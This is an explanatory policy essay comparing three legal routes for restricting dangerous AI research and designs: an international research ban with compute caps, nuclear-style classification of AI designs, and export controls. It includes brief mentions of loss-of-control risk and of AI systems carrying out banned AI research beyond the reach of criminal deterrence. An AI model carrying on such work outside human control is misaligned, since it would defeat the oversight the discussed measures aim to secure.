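The research ban first appeared in a draft treaty on the book's website. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters call the text illustrative and say that they are not well versed in international law. *Article VIII*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, defines five categories of restricted research:

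1. Improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use.
2. Methods for training a model across scattered computers, or on consumer hardware.
3. Research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

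Model-building methods are the broadest category. Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty defines them to include architectures, the selection and generation of data, and training algorithms. It excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better ways of wording a prompt. If the treaty had been in force at the time, this category would have covered reinforcement learning from human feedback and Microsoft's recipe for the Phi models.

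The other categories mostly protect the compute cap. Training on scattered or consumer machines lets people work outside the data centres that inspectors watch, even if it doesn't produce a better model. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

An international Research Controls division would then classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They could not conduct banned research and would have to prevent everyone under their jurisdiction from conducting it. The article contains no test for choosing between the two classes, so the division would have great discretion.

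The next clause forbids governments from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research. It covers funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues explain the list's length with the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would be responsible for its part.

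These duties bind states, so a professor who teaches a banned method would break the law only if her country had made teaching it an offence. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires each country to create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and imposes penalties strong enough to deter violations. Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. Governments might start with milder restrictions on publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed.

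### The November 2025 agreement

Scher and colleagues revised the text two months after the book appeared, and the new version is narrower. It restricts improvements in training only if they would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed. The restriction on distributed training applies to methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits. Other kinds of AI no longer have their own category, but the general rule still covers research on them that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence. Both chip categories remain. A new clause permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, if it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

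The research rules operate alongside these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same possibility of an exception |

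The AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved techniques, would reverse the usual burden of proof. For a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show that every method is on the list, and officials would not have to prove that any method came from banned research.

Very few people would have the power to move these boundaries. Under the treaty draft, a technical secretariat could redefine restricted research. In the November version, the Director-General of the technical body can change the boundary immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. That council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. Other members send representatives to the Research Controls division but have no veto. A line of research could therefore become forbidden in every member state before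 any government had voted on it. The arrangement is designed to be fast because a new training method could spread in days, but it would make it hard for researchers to know in advance what is legal.

### Research, sharing and possession

Both texts forbid doing banned research and passing it on, but neither mentions possession of a design. An engineer who remembers a banned method, or has it in an old notebook, would not violate either text, though her government would have to stop her from developing it further, teaching it or posting it online. The agreement would allow, but not require, a government to make possession a crime if it decided that it could not prevent banned research otherwise.

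The provision closest to a possession rule would require each country to provide secure means of reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research. The articles do not specify whether a discoverer must hand over her notes or delete her code. The agreement is much stricter about hardware, since nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

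Designs that are already public would mostly stay available. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, and the drafters accept that governments cannot stop people from using them. The agreement instead limits how far anyone may develop them, so it sets a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A small group with an unmonitored cluster could still exceed that threshold, since 16 H100s would reach it in about ten weeks.

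Whether the restrictions would cover published methods is less certain. The treaty draft restricts "improvements", which suggests new work, and Scher describes inspectors checking training code for novel methods. But the clause against teaching and publishing has no exception for material already in print. The Research Controls division would have to decide whether a university could keep teaching a method from a 2024 paper. Scher would also have companies secure the unpublished methods they now hold, so that outsiders learn only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

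### Objections and replies

One objection is that the categories are vague. A researcher often cannot tell whether an idea will "significantly" raise capabilities until she has tested it, and Scher acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. The drafters reply that the Research Controls division would answer questions and update its definitions, much as a US agency already makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information is secret. The whitelist would settle the question for larger training runs, but it would not help someone working with pen and paper or a few chips. The drafters have not yet said which work of that kind would be banned, and Scher explicitly leaves that question to others.

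A ban would also prevent some beneficial research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about this one. They expect negligible damage outside AI because existing models could keep running and work on specific applications could continue. This is plausible for a program that reads X-rays, but less so for general methods. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made models far more useful. A halt is supposed to give safety research time to catch up, but its rules might forbid some of that research.

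Another objection is that the agreement would give governments dangerous powers to track researchers and monitor computing. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence. Scher concedes that officials could use some of the compliance checks to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

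How much a ban would slow progress is also uncertain. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the yearly rate of improvement, on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion, four years of progress would multiply effective compute by at most 1.6 instead of 81, and the cap would hold for decades. This calculation assumes that people do the research, but Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. Criminal penalties would not deter copies of a model, and anyone with an unmonitored cluster could use them to do the research. The November agreement lets existing models keep running partly because its drafters judged in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance AI research. Each more capable model released before an agreement makes that permission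 riskier.

The hardest objection concerns countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, someone else might reach the same point in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues would therefore deny AI chips to non-members and offer members supervised access to them. If a country persisted, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They acknowledge that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they consider even one superintelligence too many. But attacking a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that an agreement is meant to prevent.

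The drafters accept that the political will did not exist in 2025, and they propose to build up to the agreement in stages, beginning with declarations and exchanges of information. MIRI has since pointed to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees, but a slowdown is a much smaller commitment than a halt that might last decades. Any member could also leave the agreement on twelve months' notice. It would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but its researchers would keep the knowledge they had gained.

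## The case for making dangerous AI designs secret by law

MIRI's agreement would stop dangerous AI research everywhere. A government that wants the research to continue under its own control could instead make the results secret. Its agencies and cleared developers could hold the designs, but sharing them with anyone else would be a crime. The United States has treated nuclear weapon designs this way since 1946, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses that system as the precedent for classifying AI research.

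Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. A rule on releasing finished models would not stop someone from reading how a model works and training another one. They therefore propose that developers need approval to release a model, and that researchers publish sensitive findings only after the government has declassified them. One country could adopt such a law without waiting for a treaty. The law would also appeal to officials who worry less about catastrophe than about rival states, because it would keep valuable methods from those states too.

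Mark and Scher want Congress to consider making dangerous AI designs secret by law before anything goes wrong. Governments have usually regulated a technology after a disaster. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They fear that regulating AI after a disaster would be too late.

### What counts as a nuclear secret

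Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The Act has a category of secret information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this category to include all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until officials declassify it or move it to another category.

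The U.S. Code defines "design" broadly, to include specifications and drawings, the information in them, and the research data behind that information. It defines "atomic weapon" more narrowly, as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one. A missile that carries a warhead does not count if the two can be separated. Congress thus chose to keep the explosive and its fuel secret under this law, but not the separable missile. The same approach would be hard to apply to AI, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose.

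Most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the law classifies Restricted Data as soon as it is created, even if a student works it out alone. Part of the reason is that research keeps its value. Mark and Scher contrast it with troop movements, which soon change, while a published finding stays available for good. If secrecy began only when an official classified a discovery, the discoverer could publish it before any official had heard of it.

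In practice the doctrine is less strict than its name suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Energy Department can classify information that private people produced on their own only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides to in writing. The department must then announce the decision, though not the details. For new information in general, the department's Director of Classification considers whether knowledgeable observers already know it, whether it would help a foreign state or terrorists build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. The regulations presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives should be secret and that basic science, including mathematics and engineering, should not.

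### The crimes and the injunction

The Act punishes particular acts, and the penalties in the U.S. Code depend heavily on the offender's state of mind.

| Act | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it or has access to it | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it or has access to it | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | Ten years in prison |
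| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Removing, altering or destroying documents used in certain nuclear work | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient unauthorised | Fine of $12,500 |

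Simply having Restricted Data is not one of these offences. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home and locks it in a drawer commits none of them. She risks ten years in prison if she shows it to a colleague and has reason to believe that someone will use it against the United States. The U.S. Code requires actual intent to convict the colleague of receiving it, although Zhang and Henderson's summary of the Act suggests that "reason to believe" is enough.

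An AI law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would slow the spread of a design without criminalizing everyone who had a copy. It would also let independent discoverers keep and use what they found. That gap is tolerable for bombs because someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium, which the Act controls separately. The gap is larger for model weights, which need only chips to run. To restrict designs to the state and cleared developers, Congress would have to add a possession offence, which the nuclear law lacks.

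Other laws already fill part of the gap for government secrets. Mark and Scher describe Jack Teixeira, a National Guard member who pleaded guilty in 2024 to wilfully retaining and transmitting defence information after secret documents circulated on the chat service Discord. Prosecutors tend to prefer the Espionage Act even when the secrets are nuclear. Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested in 2008, had passed an Israeli agent roughly 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, and prosecutors treated the matter as espionage. In any trial, the government may have to reveal or confirm the secret in court, so agencies often deal with leaks through internal discipline.

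The Act also lets the government go to court before a leak, because the Attorney General can seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or "is about to engage" in a violation. An injunction against publication is a prior restraint, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional.

### United States v. The Progressive

The government used this power against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees about the hydrogen bomb for an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". According to Zhang and Henderson, he worked from publicly available information, but by combining it he revealed a breakthrough in nuclear physics that few people then knew about.

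The Energy Department asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger came from setting out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The law treats bomb designs as secret no matter who works them out, so the government did not have to show that Morland had stolen anything or seen a classified document.

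Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. He reasoned that freedom of speech could not protect information destructive enough to end both speech and life. He also made the mental element easy to satisfy. Zhang and Henderson read him as assuming that the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could do harm. On that reading, the law would treat an editor who sincerely wanted to inform a public debate much the same as one who did not care about the consequences.

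No higher court ruled on the injunction. A newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter that covered the sources for developing the bomb. Stopping *The Progressive* could no longer keep the secret, so the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed Morland's article that November. Warren's decision does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher call the case the only one to have tested nuclear secrecy directly against the First Amendment.

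The government's theory would matter a great deal for AI, where progress often comes from combining published methods. A guide that put ten known training techniques in the right order might help a developer more than any of the original papers. The Code of Federal Regulations already addresses this kind of danger in its provisions on "classification by association or compilation". But an injunction stops only the people it names. Others may reach the same result from the same sources, and the government has to find each of them in time to stop them.

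### Secrecy orders on patents

A second US law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government make inventions secret one at a time. The government can put a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). UpCounsel, a legal services company, adds that the order is not a ruling on whether the invention deserves a patent. The inventor can seek compensation but has no automatic right to it.

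The encyclopaedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* notes that the government must renew each order every year, except during a declared war or national emergency. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 orders in effect at the end of the 2017 fiscal year, most of which officials routinely renew each year. An online analysis, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), since updated, puts the total for 2025 at 6,543. The government added 102 orders that year and lifted 30. At that rate, lifting the existing orders would take more than two centuries, even if the government issued no new ones. It has lifted orders much faster in the past, ending more than 6,500 wartime orders after 1945.

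Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop. "John Doe" orders, which bind inventors whose work the government has no property interest in, matter most for private AI research. The government issued 39 of these in fiscal 2017 and 18 in fiscal 2025, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. The Federation of American Scientists points out that officials have not released their current criteria, so nobody outside government can tell whether they choose well.

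A secrecy order has a clear advantage over born secrecy because the inventor learns exactly what she may not disclose. But it can cover only inventions that somebody tries to patent. Companies that keep their training methods as trade secrets don't submit them to the patent office, and neither do researchers who post theirs online. The Act would therefore not cover most algorithmic insights.

### Whether the nuclear law already covers some AI models

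Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that the government may not need a new law for one kind of dangerous model. The Atomic Energy Act applies to bomb designs from any source. If a chatbot assembled public facts into instructions for a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data, just as Morland's article was. They see a high chance that a court would hold someone liable for communicating it. Officials who suspected a problem could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces.

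The argument applies more broadly to open-weight models. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers that get through would be secret. It can't filter them reliably once it publishes the weights. Zhang and Henderson argue that if users can retrieve nuclear design information from the weights, the model itself might be born secret from the moment training put the information there. The government could then seek an injunction before the release.

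Developers' own safety warnings could establish the mental element of the offense. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real risks in fields including nuclear weapons. Under Judge Warren's approach, a prosecutor could cite such a statement as evidence that a developer had reason to expect harm. This would create a bad incentive, because a company that tested its models and published the results would be easier to convict than one that never tested them.

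There are good reasons to doubt that courts would go this far. Morland knew what his article contained, while a developer may not know what a determined user can extract from a model's billions of weights. The Act also requires reason to believe that someone *will* use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and another judge might require more than a possibility that someone would. Under the Energy Department's rules, a senior official would first have to classify privately produced information in writing. Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights responsible for the nuclear knowledge might be secret. But Mark and Scher note that researchers largely do not understand how models work inside, so a developer could not be confident of finding and removing those weights. The government would probably have to restrict the whole file, including everything useful in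 it.

Even if Zhang and Henderson are right, the Act covers only nuclear information, not a model that can break into computers or help someone grow a virus. It could also block state laws. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never took effect, would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the federal Act may already bar states from regulating the nuclear part.

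### A new law for AI research

Mark and Scher consider a broader scheme that would make AI research secret. Writing in September 2025, they found that no federal agency had the authority to do this, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Agencies could then classify different kinds of research, including work that companies and universities did without government money. Researchers who published classified work would face consequences like those for publishing other classified information. The Atomic Energy Act also applies to academic researchers, and its declassification procedures could serve as a model.

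The 1954 version of the Act is the closer precedent for a system of cleared developers. The 1946 law had kept nuclear technology almost entirely in government hands. Congress relaxed it so that industry could use nuclear research to build power stations, and told officials to release information that no longer posed an "undue risk". With AI, the government would instead be restricting designs that private companies already hold and methods that their employees already know. Officials would have to decide whom to clear and what to do about engineers who failed the check but still remembered the methods.

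The law would also need to define which designs are secret. The nuclear category works reasonably well because few people need to know how to design a bomb except to build one. Suppose Congress made secret any method that cuts the cost of training a frontier model by half. A graduate student might discover one while trying to save money on a medical model, and she would probably not know how it would affect the cost of a frontier model. Under a born-secret rule, she could be handling classified information without any way to tell. Requiring a written decision before the secrecy took effect would prevent this, but she could then publish the method before the decision was made.

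Mark and Scher consider classification a legally possible way to reduce the risk, though they say they do not specifically endorse prioritizing it. They expect the constitutional test for prior restraints to be the largest obstacle. The government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons do when it sought secrecy about them, but Mark and Scher think it had no comparable evidence about AI.

### What secrecy would cost

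Officials have stronger reasons to keep information secret than to release it. An official may lose her job for releasing something dangerous, but she will probably never hear about it if she keeps something harmless secret. The growing number of patent secrecy orders in effect is consistent with this, although it doesn't prove that any particular order is unjustified. Supporters of classification can reply that nuclear law has safeguards against excessive secrecy. The U.S. Code requires continuous review of what officials can declassify. Departmental rules forbid classifying information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. People with access to Restricted Data can challenge its status without retaliation, and members of the public can propose declassification.

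Those safeguards would work poorly for AI. An agency has 60 days to first respond to a challenge, and the challenger can appeal if there is no answer after 180 days. Those 180 days are three-quarters of the eight months in which the compute needed for training halves. By the time an appeal succeeded, other researchers might have published the same method abroad. Most AI research consists of mathematics and engineering, which are presumed unclassified. Keeping that presumption would exempt nearly everything, and dropping it would let officials classify general scientific knowledge.

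Secrecy could also make AI less safe, because outside researchers find flaws by studying published methods and models. Supporters can answer that the government could clear safety researchers as well as developers. The Atomic Energy Act encourages a "free interchange of ideas and criticism" about nuclear science. But clearance would help researchers at large companies and national laboratories much more than a university group with students from several countries, since the Act generally forbids sharing Restricted Data with other nations.

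A secrecy law would also concentrate power. The state would decide who could work on the most capable systems, and companies that already had clearance would face less competition. Zhang and Henderson see an early form of this problem in nuclear testing, where informal talks with the government may work for a handful of large laboratories but smaller developers need a clear process. Congress could require officials to clear any developer who met published security standards. That would protect competition, but it would not protect the public's ability to judge what the government and its contractors were building.

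Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether restricting information is the right approach once ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct secrets from public sources. They recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work, but Phillips had wanted to show that it needed to guard plutonium better, because almost any intelligent person could produce the design. Zhang and Henderson likewise suggest that governments might do better to intervene at a later step than to restrict the information. For a nuclear bomb, that step is getting the plutonium, but an attack on software has no equivalent step.

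## The case for licensing the transfer of AI designs through export controls

Export controls restrict the inventor of a design less than a secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act does. She can devise the design, keep it and share it with fellow citizens, but she may need a licence before she passes it to a foreigner. The United States has already applied such controls to AI models, and China proposed its own in October 2026.

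### How export law treats information

The main US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, mostly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods such as chips, software such as training programs, and technology. "Technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, whether or not the information is in physical form. Both a memo about a training method and an engineer's spoken explanation of it can therefore be technology.

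Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS gives each type of item on its control list a classification number. It created 4E091 for model weights, with the 4 standing for computers and the E for technology. Anyone who wilfully exports a controlled item without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison.

BIS has long treated sending code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An engineer in California who explains a controlled method to a visiting colleague from India has exported it to India under the deemed-export rule, which exempts permanent residents and some refugees. The rule does not cover explaining the method to another American, whatever he plans to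 do with it.

Until recently, BIS did not regard the use of software over the internet as an export. It said in several advisory opinions that a foreign customer could run a program on a US server without a licence, provided the customer could not download the program and received no code or controlled technology. On that view, an AI company could sell access to a closed model worldwide, because the weights never left its servers.

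BIS can also tell a single company by letter that certain exports need a licence, even if no published rule would have required one. These "is-informed" letters take effect without public consultation and bind only the firms that receive them.

### The exclusion for published information

The regulations do not apply to most technology and software that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing. A licence requirement could do little to control information that any foreign reader can already get, and the exclusion also means that most scientific publishing does not need a licence.

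Under the exclusion for published information, the company that spreads its AI design most widely faces the lightest rule. Suppose two US companies train equally capable models and BIS controls the weights of both. The first must apply for a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil. The second needs no licence to post its weights for anyone to download, in Brazil or in China. However, a developer that lets people download its weights but forbids them to pass on copies may not have published them in the legal sense.

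The same exclusion covers algorithmic insights described in public papers. BIS could narrow it for AI, as officials did for encryption software in the 1990s, but its one general rule on model weights explicitly exempted open models.

### The rise and removal of 4E091

BIS issued that rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. That threshold is a hundred times the ceiling that MIRI would place on training runs. The classification did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or code. According to Mondaq (2025), BIS did not believe any existing model met the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

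Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials would have presumed refusal for destinations outside a short list of allied countries. Companies based in the listed countries could have used an exception if they met conditions on certification and reporting. BIS also told exporters to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign-based customers wanted to rent computing power to train a model of this size.

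The rule also covered weights made abroad if they were trained on chips subject to US export law. Export lawyers call this kind of provision a foreign direct product rule. A developer in Dubai that trained a model on Nvidia chips might have needed US permission to send its own weights to Egypt.

BIS extended the exemption for published weights to any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful published one. If a laboratory published weights trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, every closed model below that figure would become exempt on the same day. BIS also exempted closed models built on published weights with further training of up to 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

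These exemptions make sense if the aim is to protect an advantage, since a rival gains little from a closed model when a stronger one has been published. But BIS compared models by the number of operations used to train them, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. A closed model trained with better methods could be more capable than a larger published one and still be exempt. One open release, even by a foreign laboratory, could also have raised the cut-off for the whole industry.

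The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it was abandoning the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the announcement a rescission, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule and that the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress. National Law Review noted in July 2026 that officials could have revived the control on weights without notice.

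BIS finally deleted 4E091 in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also deleted the provision on weights trained abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The new rule controls computing power instead. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from evading limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a foreign data centre can provide companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries with the equivalent of about 758 H100 chips before its suppliers need a licence. At the speed MIRI's figures imply, that many H100s would take about four years to perform 10^26 operations.

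The limit would therefore make it slow for a Chinese company to train a model of the size that 4E091 covered, at least from one data centre or a linked group of them. A company could still rent below the limit from each of several unconnected operators. The rule also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exports, and it does not stop a US developer from sending finished weights abroad.

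BIS has also used conditions on chip sales to control some weights indirectly. When it allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

### The letters to Anthropic

Between abandoning 4E091 and deleting it, the Commerce Department tried a much more forceful approach. On 12 June 2026, it issued an order to Anthropic in the form of an is-informed letter. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans.

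The department cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military intelligence that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq (2026), says the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives the second ground some factual support. But it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. It adds that the department did not identify which controlled item the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on such a link. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees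 in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Around the same time, OpenAI reportedly agreed to give the government the right to approve some of its customers. The department could therefore influence who received a model through negotiation as well as licences.

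The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of talks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards, but in July National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions. The department's decision applied only to those two models, so it could send a similar letter about another model.

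### China's Announcement 48

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions in Announcement 48. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of them relate to AI. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. They took comments until 15 November.

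For large models, the draft covers much more of the design than 4E091 did. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and techniques for faster training and inference. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that the control applies to any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or has "global leading capability".

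As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations. The largest used about a fifth of that. But four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. The two tests give different results because many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which activates only a small part of the network for each piece of text.

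By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The name of one of the four models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the threshold. If all the parameters were active, the total would be 4.3 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold.

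A parameter test covers such models, but developers choose the number of parameters and could keep it just below two trillion. The capability test is harder to avoid but also harder to apply. It covers models that rank in the world's top ten on public evaluations, and the measures include safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. A small, cheap model could therefore need a licence because it has become popular. The draft names no ranking body, and ranking bodies often disagree.

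The commerce ministry says that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services without a licence. The draft excludes model weights that are already public, and a ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance on filing for open-source technology. But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the *South China Morning Post* that the practical meaning of this promise was unclear. If clearance is automatic, developers will only have to file paperwork, but if officials can delay it, they will decide which Chinese models the rest of the world can download. ChinaTalk notes that the draft gives developers a reason to publish before the final rules arrive.

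The announcement immediately required companies to register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand, including unfinished exports, until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register when they sell a technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or come under foreign control. The last situation resembles that of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk.

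| Measure | What needed a licence | Threshold | Online access | Published weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classification 4E091, January 2025 | Weights of closed models | 10^26 operations | Not covered | Exempt | Abandoned in May 2025, deleted in November 2026 |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named models and access to them | None | Covered | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Controls lifted on 30 June 2026 |
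| China's Announcement 48, October 2026 | Weights, code, architecture and training techniques | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Exempt | Exempt if already public; fast clearance promised for open-source technology | Draft, with registration required in the meantime |

These measures had different aims. The letter to Anthropic responded to a specific danger, the models' ability to attack software. ChinaTalk thinks China's controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, although other parts of the draft, such as those on cyber capabilities, concern state security. A country can sensibly use licences to keep a commercial lead, but it may then restrict a harmless model that competitors want and approve a dangerous one that they don't.

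### Bills on imports and downloads

Export controls do not stop an American from downloading a Chinese model. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. His bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would impose the same criminal penalties as the Export Control Reform Act. Critics pointed out that downloading a model's weights could count as importing them, so a student who downloaded DeepSeek's model might face up to 20 years in prison.

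The bill comes closer to a ban on possession than any of the export measures, because it would apply to ordinary users as well as developers. But it would punish people for importing a design, not for possessing one. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. In July 2026 National Law Review was still advising US companies on choosing between American and Chinese models, though it warned that some uses of Chinese models could violate existing export rules.

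### Rivals abroad and misuse at home

Supporters of export controls can point out that the government already has the legal authority to impose them, whereas a treaty needs other countries' consent and a secrecy law for AI needs an act of Congress. The Commerce Department imposed controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within days of their release. Export controls are also easier to reverse than an order for everyone to destroy their copies of a design. The department granted exemptions after two weeks and lifted the controls a few days later.

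Licensing also suits dual-use technology, because officials can judge each transfer separately rather than decide whether a model is good or bad in general. They can approve a sale to a hospital in Canada and refuse one to a military laboratory in China. Researchers at home can keep working, publishing and checking each other's results. This approach is sensible for officials who mainly fear hostile states, because those states have the chips and engineers to make full use of a stolen or purchased design.

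Export controls offer little protection from people inside the country. An American who uses a lawfully obtained model to attack a hospital's computers has exported nothing. Other criminal laws would apply to the attack, but usually only after it had happened. A US company would not need an export licence to build a system that it could not control. Supporters can fairly reply that no single law has to cover every danger, but export controls cannot replace DNA screening or a limit on AI research for anyone who worries mainly about terrorism or loss of control.

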